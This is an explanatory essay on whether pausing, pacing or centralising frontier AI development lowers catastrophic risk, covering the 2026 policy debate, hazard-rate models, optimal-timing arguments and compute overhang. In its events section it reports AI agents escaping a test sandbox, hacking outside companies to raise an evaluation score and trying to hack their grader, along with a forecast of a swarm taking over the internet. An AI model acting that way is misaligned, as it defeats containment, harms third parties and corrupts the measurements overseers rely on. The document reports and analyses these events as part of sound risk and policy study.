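# Does slowing, centralising or institutionalising AI development raise or lower catastrophic risk?

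## The question and how it arose

Since 2023, and much more urgently since the summer of 2026, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether the world should hold back the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters want to prevent a catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI or a disaster of comparable scale. Most proposals for preventing one concern the frontier, which is the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. Others take it seriously but argue that holding AI back would make a catastrophe more likely.

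### Three interventions and two ways they could backfire

Slowing AI means lowering the rate at which frontier models gain new capabilities. A pause stops capability advances for a period, after which development resumes. Pacing slows them without stopping them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level comes into existence, in one country or worldwide.

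Centralising AI means replacing several competing frontier developers with a single government-backed or multinational project. Its attraction is that the developers that join no longer have to race each other.

Building public safety institutions means giving government bodies the staff and legal powers to test, monitor or license frontier AI. This does not have to slow AI development, but it can be combined with slowing or centralising it. A slowdown needs somebody to check that companies comply, unless it relies on trust alone.

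Overhang and first-mover advantage could undo the benefit. An overhang is unused potential for progress, in hardware or methods, that builds up while development is held back and that developers can use at once when it resumes. If factories keep producing chips during a two-year pause, the first model trained afterwards can use far more computing power than the last one before it, and two years' worth of progress may arrive in a single jump. First-mover advantage is what a developer or state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. A large advantage tempts every competitor to skimp on safety work, and a careless developer may gain it if only the careful ones slow down.

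The dispute is therefore about the difference between the chance of catastrophe with the intervention and the chance without it. Evidence that AI is dangerous does not settle the matter, because the danger exists in both cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading developer at full speed runs a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, and that slowing down would cut this to 5 percent. Suppose also that slowing gives a careless rival a probability *p* of overtaking, and that a rival in the lead would run a 20 percent risk. Total risk under the slowdown is then 5(1 − *p*) + 20*p* percent, which is below 10 percent only if *p* is less than one third. Two people could accept all these danger figures and still disagree about slowing, because one puts the rival's chance of overtaking at 10 percent and the other puts it at 50 percent.

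### Why chips matter, and what changes when AI does the research

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer passes enormous quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Chips do the arithmetic for these adjustments, so a developer with more chips can train a larger model on more data and run more experiments on how to build the next one. In a policy paper on the contest between the United States and China, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. The paper also argues for preserving the American lead in chips, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the point, but the mechanism is not in serious dispute. Better methods matter too, since they get more capability out of the same hardware.

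Until recently people did nearly all the work of finding better methods. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that models could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years earlier, but now did most of the programming at the leading AI developers. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, divides the development into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and grade the results with some help from AI. In the second, where Parekh places the industry now, AI does most of the work under human supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for this feedback, in which AI improves the AI that comes after it.

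There is some measured evidence that the feedback has started. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The finding covers only Anthropic. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though he thinks they could "in the near future".

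Chips can now run AI systems that do research, so a company that stockpiles chips during a pause in AI development can run many more automated researchers as soon as the pause ends.

### From the 2023 letter to the incidents of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

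The mood changed on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents had hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face (which hosts open-source AI models) and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman had been a leading proponent of faster development, but he now said that the industry might have to pace itself so that society had time to adapt.

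A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. An early tally by Andrew Trask, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. Anthropic had 546 signers (just under a tenth of its staff), OpenAI had 350 (3.3 percent) and Google DeepMind had 199 (1.9 percent). Across the three companies, about 4 percent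 of staff had signed. That is a lot of people for a public statement about their own employers' products, but it does not indicate what the other 96 percent believed.

Two further developments preceded the September calls. Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, a danger that comes from human misuse and doesn't require loss of control over AI. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon warned that AI could kill all humanity by the end of the decade. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science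 at Anthropic, echoed the warning.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which, by his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater skill might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The July events are solid evidence that containment can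 fail and that agents can pursue a score in ways their developer never wanted, but the takeover of the internet is Amodei's forecast.

Amodei's plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

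Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, backed the call within a day, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Google's leadership also backed it, according to Martin. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, disagreed.

This kind of agreement committed nobody to anything. Martin compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would be better off if all held back but none wants to hold back alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong reason not to stall, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he objected to leaving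 the remedy to the industry, and pointed out that Amodei was running the winning company while proposing the speed limit.

### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, responded on September 15. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he told reporters, because the country would lose its edge to China. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he also rejected a transnational regulator and said companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should." Amodei's proposal stopped short of a moratorium, but Johnson's preference for self-regulation does conflict with the essay. Amodei wanted governments involved because he thought some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without them.

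Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a more mixed line over the following weeks. He told Congress that American firms needed to produce more open-source AI to compete with China. He also said that Chinese companies distil US models, meaning that they train their own models on the output of American ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported that Bessent refused to let government become a "liability shield" for the AI companies. By early October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

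President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Even so, he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September on a channel for their countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

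Chinese commentators saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not. The state-run *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted several who said both sides wanted to contain China. Amodei had indeed paired his call to slow down with a demand for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said, "No company will actually slow down." He thought each firm wanted the others to stop while it kept going. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

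How much the United States can slow down depends partly on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its closest rival. The two sides measure this lead differently. Qi cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Amodei has estimated that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Both figures can be right, because a small gap in test scores can exist alongside a lead of many months, but only a figure in months shows how long the leader could slow down without being overtaken.

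### The second essay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators at frontier companies. It would also impose a waiting period before a new model could help improve the next one, and block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because the benefits are great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

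This time Anthropic also acted alone. It put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, and adopted a 14-day waiting period, though The Straits Times noted that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved staff from capability teams to safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. They are still a modest counterexample to Ma's prediction that nobody would slow down, but their small size shows how little a company in this race thinks it can give up on its own.

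### The main camps

Opinion in December 2026 falls roughly into four camps. Some people want governments to halt AI development by treaty, because they doubt that anyone can keep control of much more capable systems. Amodei and those who share his view want to control the pace of frontier development together with allied democracies, and to include China as far as verification allows. Johnson and Bessent want to keep racing, with companies responsible for doing so carefully, because they think losing the American lead is the greater danger. Others, including Trump judging by his September remarks, doubt that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify any of these restraints.

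The camps overlap. Lifland and colleagues advocate pacing, but the simplest of their options is a mandatory temporary pause. They also expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker methods to steal. Centralised projects can appeal to more than one camp. A supporter of a treaty might want a single international project to carry out whatever development the treaty still permits, while someone intent on beating China might want a national one.

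## What extra time buys

The case for slowing down is easiest to examine by imagining a single frontier developer, with no rival to overtake it and no spare chips piling up during a pause. Even then, delay carries some risk, because the developer's existing models stay in use and can do harm at any time. Delay lowers the chance of catastrophe only if research in the meantime removes more risk than the waiting adds.

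### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State hazard builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses asteroid strikes as an example. A civilisation that cannot deflect asteroids runs about twice as much risk in two centuries as in one. Step hazard comes from a risky transition, such as creating the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and does not grow with the length of the wait beforehand.

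Frontier AI involves both state hazard and step hazard. The longer a capable model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions, which is state hazard. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds step hazard.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combined the two in a group of papers from the autumn of 2026. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the hazard rate λ as

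λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month, assuming none has happened before.

- F is the capability of the frontier. It runs from 0, where AI automates software engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month of having a model of capability F in the world.
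- k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises. Multiplied together, they give the step hazard per month.
- S is safety knowledge, the stock of methods and understanding that makes models of a given capability less dangerous. The factor e^(−S) equals 1 when there is no such knowledge and shrinks as the stock grows. Every additional 0.69 units halve the hazard.

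Adding up λ over the whole takeoff period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

If safety knowledge never grew, a developer that moved at half speed would spend twice as long at each level of capability, which would double the state hazard. The step hazard would not change, because the developer would still take the same steps. Slowing down would therefore make a catastrophe more likely. In this model, the case for delay depends entirely on S, what people learn while they wait.

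In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. They drop the assumption, common in earlier work on growth and risk, that a society which stopped developing would be perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, a society that stands still remains exposed to it. Faster development can then lower the total risk, because protective technologies arrive sooner and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they also pointed out that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which is the state-hazard effect in Gan's equation.

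That earlier version dealt with "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together. Pacing would slow frontier AI capabilities while safety research continued, so it would change the direction of progress as well as its speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore give a good reason not to slow science in general, but a weaker reason not to slow one branch of it if that branch creates most of the danger and the protective work can continue without it.

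### What a year is worth in Gan's model

To put numbers into the equation, Gan used an example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it cuts the probability to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that this regime has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the probability that much.

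Safety research adds 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, or about 1.03 a year. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, an extra year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same figure and says that the numbers describe a scenario and "are not estimates".

All the model's main inputs, including the length of the takeoff period, the 75 percent and the 40 percent, are judgments rather than measurements. Citing the model as evidence that a year of research helps would also be circular, because Gan chose the productivity figure to make a year help by the amount the AI Futures Project had judged likely. The model can still show which judgments matter most.

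In Gan's scenario, waiting adds very little risk early on because the models at the start of the takeoff period are far less dangerous than those at the end. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The 12-month pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard and removes 0.89. Under Gan's rule, one more month of pause lowers risk if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard during the pause.

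At the start of the takeoff period, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so the pause breaks even if *m* is only 0.0017, about one fiftieth of the productivity that Gan assumes. Someone with very little faith in safety research should therefore still favour an early pause in this scenario, provided that the only aim is to lower this risk and there is no rival or overhang. Late in the takeoff period, from month 15.9, a further month of pause adds more risk than it removes, even at the assumed productivity, because the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge has less future hazard to reduce.

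Productivity matters a great deal for the size of the benefit. Applying Gan's formula to longer pauses and to less productive research gives these probabilities of catastrophe, all starting from 75 percent:

| Length of pause | Productivity as Gan assumes | Half of that | A quarter of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 years | 8% | 29% | 50% |
| 4 years | 5% | 20% | 43% |

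The figures probably make long pauses look better than they are. They are based on the assumptions that the fourth year of research is as productive as the first and that the stock of compute stays constant throughout.

Many people also put the initial risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25 percent risk, a year's pause at the assumed productivity would lower it to about 10 percent. The proportional reduction is similar, but the pause would prevent a catastrophe in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 35. People who start from the lower figure therefore have less reason to accept the other drawbacks of a slowdown.

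### When to stop waiting

Gan's model ends when AI surpasses the top experts. Older work addresses the simpler question of when to launch a dangerous system that becomes safer with every year of preparation. Binder (2021) weighs two risks in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Each year of waiting carries a background risk *b* that humanity dies out from some other cause, and launching carries a one-off risk *p* that falls as safety research advances.

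Waiting makes sense as long as another year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. If the launch risk *p* shrinks at a steady rate *r* and the annual background risk is *b*, the best time to launch is when *p* reaches *b*/(*b* + *r*). In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, so the threshold is about 1 percent. On those figures, waiting is better if launching today would be riskier than that.

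Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a similar trade-off but counts a different loss, and reaches very different conclusions. The background danger in his model is that people now alive die of disease, old age and other causes, as about 170,000 do every day. A successful superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, so each year of delay means deaths that an earlier launch might have prevented. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

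Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. A launch that kills everybody with probability *x* would therefore raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

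The acceptable risk is much lower if the launch can be postponed. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the yearly rate at which safety work cuts the risk. If *r* is 10 percent, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19 percent.

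Bostrom's formula has nearly the same form as Binder's, but its background hazard is 25 times as large. For a system that would be 20 percent likely to cause a catastrophe today, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's model implies waiting eight months, while Binder's figures imply waiting about 29 years. Both calculations make the same assumptions about the danger of AI and the progress of safety research, so the whole difference comes from whether they count the deaths of individuals or only the extinction of humanity.

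Bostrom also finds that an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for a starting risk of 50 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, since people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait drops to 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, and to about one year if it falls by 99 percent a year, because little risk remains by then. Long waits make sense when progress is slow but still fast enough to reduce the risk substantially. However, if the starting risk is 99 percent and there is no safety progress at all, the best choice is never to launch.

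Some of these answers are sensitive to the assumptions. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the answer for 1 percent annual progress changes from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it changes back to an immediate launch.

### A pause before or after the dangerous system exists

In the simple version of Bostrom's model, safety research progresses at a constant rate. He thinks it is more realistic to divide that progress into several phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the actual system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

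In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent for the following year. The rate then drops back to 5 percent and eventually to 2 percent. The best plan is to pause once AGI exists, for about nine months if the starting risk is 20 percent, or for 1.3 years, until the period of fast progress ends, if it is 50 percent.

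If the decision-maker could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan in both cases would be to skip the five years of slow progress and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice follows directly from the rates he assumed, which are guesses about research on a system that nobody has built yet.

Gan's scenario points the other way and favours a pause at the very beginning, since early knowledge protects against every later step. The disagreement depends on two assumptions, which Gan varied. When safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff period, an immediate pause was still best. When half of the early knowledge became useless for later models, the best start moved only to month 2. With both changes together, it moved to month 9. A 12-month pause starting then left a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared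 with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Having no pause raised the probability by 48 percentage points over the best-timed pause. Bostrom expects productivity to rise by much more than threefold, and would object that the gap between the two start dates is small only because Gan assumed a smaller rise.

Extra time can provide information as well as protection. Bostrom tried a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the tests lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, passing the tests allowed earlier launches, so the average wait fell from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rose slightly. With a fixed launch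 date, developers couldn't wait longer after bad results. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom says he counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a preface to an online version, he says that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. He also acknowledges that his 2003 work pointed in the opposite direction. If future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile in theory, as long as it lowers the chance that they never live. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

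The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was not satisfied with these disclaimers. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that superintelligence offers excellent prospects of longer life if it works, but he objects that Bostrom's calculation excludes future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that the calculation matches what people want even for themselves. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. And he argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

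The first objection changes the numbers, and Binder's much lower threshold indicates roughly by how much. The second is a claim about preferences that Häggström does not support with a survey, though Bostrom allows for some risk aversion and still finds only moderately longer waits. Consent is a separate matter, because even if 19 percent were the right threshold for maximising life expectancy, that would not give a company or government the authority to take a 19 percent risk with everyone else's lives.

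### Does safety research turn time into protection?

Every model so far assumes that people learn something useful during the wait. People have long disagreed about whether this would happen in alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay against a pause that alignment researchers need capable models to work on. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, she said, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they produced theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit at the centre of the theoretical work, had admitted failure.

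She thought the useful progress came later, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. She expected a pause to bring a new "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because no one could refute it by experiment.

Some readers replied that Belrose was counting the wrong thing as progress. Training a model to give polite answers may not change its underlying aims, and MIRI's failure could just as well mean that the problem is very hard. History does support one of Belrose's points, that research went slowly without capable models. But a pause in advancing the frontier would not take away existing models. Had there been a pause in 2023, researchers could have kept working on GPT-4, and in a pause today they would have far more powerful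 models.

Amodei starts from much the same premise but reaches the opposite policy. He wrote in September that studying the alignment of 2023's AI systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those systems could not act coherently in the world or practise significant deception. Current systems can, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he claims that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He also expects the delay to give the public more time to decide how to use the technology, a benefit that none of the models includes.

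This is a plausible reason to think that safety research has become more productive since 2023, but it doesn't show how much a year of research would achieve. It also doesn't explain why to slow down now, since next year's models might reveal even more. Bostrom uses that possibility to justify waiting until AGI exists before pausing. Supporters of an earlier slowdown can answer that the models may already be dangerous by then, and that nobody can be sure of stopping at the right moment. The swarm of OpenAI agents that escaped in July is some evidence for this answer, because it got out of an environment built for testing.

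The AI Futures Project also wants to slow AI development but thinks a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He does not think researchers are close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and he finds the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research vague.

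Part of the disagreement is about how much remaining risk is acceptable. At the productivity Gan assumes, one year reduces the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is a large reduction but leaves a level that almost nobody would accept. Getting to 5 percent takes about four years. Someone could thus agree with Amodei's September claim about a year or two and still side with Lifland. But Amodei went further in his November essay, saying of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, which seems fair. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not even provide the year or two he asks for.

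Nate Soares of MIRI argues that calendar time may be hard to replace because alignment depends on serial effort, meaning steps that have to follow one another. A hundred more researchers can run a hundred experiments at once, but they can't start an experiment that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. If most of the remaining work is serial, more people or chips do little to make up for a short schedule. AI systems that do research faster than humans might shorten each step, as AI companies hope. This would weaken Soares's argument but not remove it, because the same systems would also speed up capability research, and people would still need time to check the safety results.

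Gan's model contains a mild version of the same limit. Half of the growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises only with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. If a developer raised that share from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent, a 20-fold increase, its safety knowledge would grow 2.7 times as fast.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving chips from customers to safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk, the same change would reduce it to 14 percent. Devoting more compute to safety research at the present speed is therefore an alternative to slowing down, although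 a developer could do both. These results depend on the same assumed productivity and on an assumed square-root rule, so they can't settle whether Soares is right.

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. Researchers can count how often a model cheats or deceives in a test before and after applying a new method. To obtain S, they would also need to know how much a given fall in cheating lowers the chance of losing control. No one can observe a series of such catastrophes and calculate the rate, and a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones.

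Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, which leaves the size of a delay's effect more uncertain than its direction. In Gan's scenario, with no rivals and no overhang, an early delay lowers risk even if safety research is very unproductive. In reality a delay has other drawbacks, and whether it is worth them depends on how productive the research is.

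## How an overhang forms and what happens when it is released

The estimates of the benefits of extra time mostly left out the chips that accumulate while a developer waits. Many critics consider this buildup the best reason not to pause. They expect developers to use the extra chips to make up the lost progress within months of the pause ending, which would leave the world less time to respond to dangerous models than if nobody had paused.

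### What builds up during a pause

A pause usually stops one activity, the training of models above some limit on compute or capability. Other inputs to progress can keep growing.

Chips are the clearest example. Gan assumes that a frontier developer's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a one-year pause. A long pause that everybody expected to last would probably slow this growth, because a ban on larger models would remove one reason to buy chips, and chipmakers plan their factories around expected orders. A short pause might hardly affect it, because factories already under construction would still open and customers would still pay to use existing models. Under the simplest proposal by Lifland and colleagues, companies would use all their compute to serve customers during the pause, which would preserve revenue they could spend on more chips.

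Methods can improve too, because researchers can test ideas on small models and later apply the successful ones to large models. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies might generate training data during a pause to use afterwards, and that their employees would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

A limit may also increase the number of developers near the frontier, because followers can catch up while the leaders are stopped. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, mentions this drawback in a note. When the limit ends, more companies start from the same point, and investors who have been waiting may have more money ready for them.

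It helps to separate three kinds of overhang:

- A hardware overhang consists of chips that developers have, or could quickly buy, but may not yet use to train larger models.
- An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale.
- A deployment overhang is the gap between what existing models could do and what people actually use them for.

A deployment overhang can arise without a pause, because training a model takes far more chips than running it. One reader of the AI Impacts post estimated that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about 8. On those figures, the chips that trained the model could run more than 1,000 copies of it as soon as training finished. Rules can also enlarge the overhang. If a government stopped companies from releasing new models but not from training them, the public would encounter several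 generations of progress at once when the rule ended.

Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He worries about explosive advances when the pause ends, in a world that has had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and governments can no longer control who has them.

### Resuming at the old rate or catching up

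AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when developers resume training larger models after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause makes every later model a year late. In the other, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump to it as soon as they are allowed to. The real outcome would probably fall somewhere between the two, but AI Impacts does not estimate where.

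Developers could catch up completely after a pause only if progress depended on chips and methods alone. They also learn from building each model, so a very large training run would go better for a company that had done one a tenth of the size the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, attract investment and talented staff, produce useful data and help with the research itself. A pause interrupts all of this. In an early post, AI Impacts therefore considers full catch-up even less realistic than it first appears. AI's help with research has grown much stronger since companies began using AI for most of their programming. This makes the post's point more important, but it also means that chips left idle during a pause would be more useful once it ends.

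An overhang also does no harm if nobody can ever use it suddenly, for example because a limit stays in force and developers can't evade it. But AI Impacts says a limit could disappear overnight if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a rival country produced something alarming. Some ways of slowing AI create little or no overhang. If a government makes compute more expensive, for instance, developers don't accumulate a stock of cheap chips to use later.

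### How much of a year survives

Gan's equations can be used to quantify partial catch-up. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and compute doubles every 6 months, so compute growth alone doubles research speed every 12 months. More capable models also speed up research, but this effect depends on their capability, not the date, so at any given level of capability it is the same with or without a pause.

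If research speed is 1 at the start of the takeoff period, it is 2^(*t*/12) after *t* months. Adding up this speed over the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff gives the total amount of research needed:

(12/ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 17.3 × 1.83 ≈ 31.7

The unit is a month of research at the initial speed.

Now suppose that the developer pauses for 12 months at the start. It comes back with four times the compute and works twice as fast. It still needs 31.7 units of research, so the length *u* of the remaining takeoff satisfies

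17.3 × 2 × (2^(*u*/12) − 1) = 31.7

This gives *u* ≈ 11.2 months. The developer reaches the final milestone 12 + 11.2 = 23.2 months after the start, compared with 18 at full speed, so a year's pause delays it by only 5.2 months.

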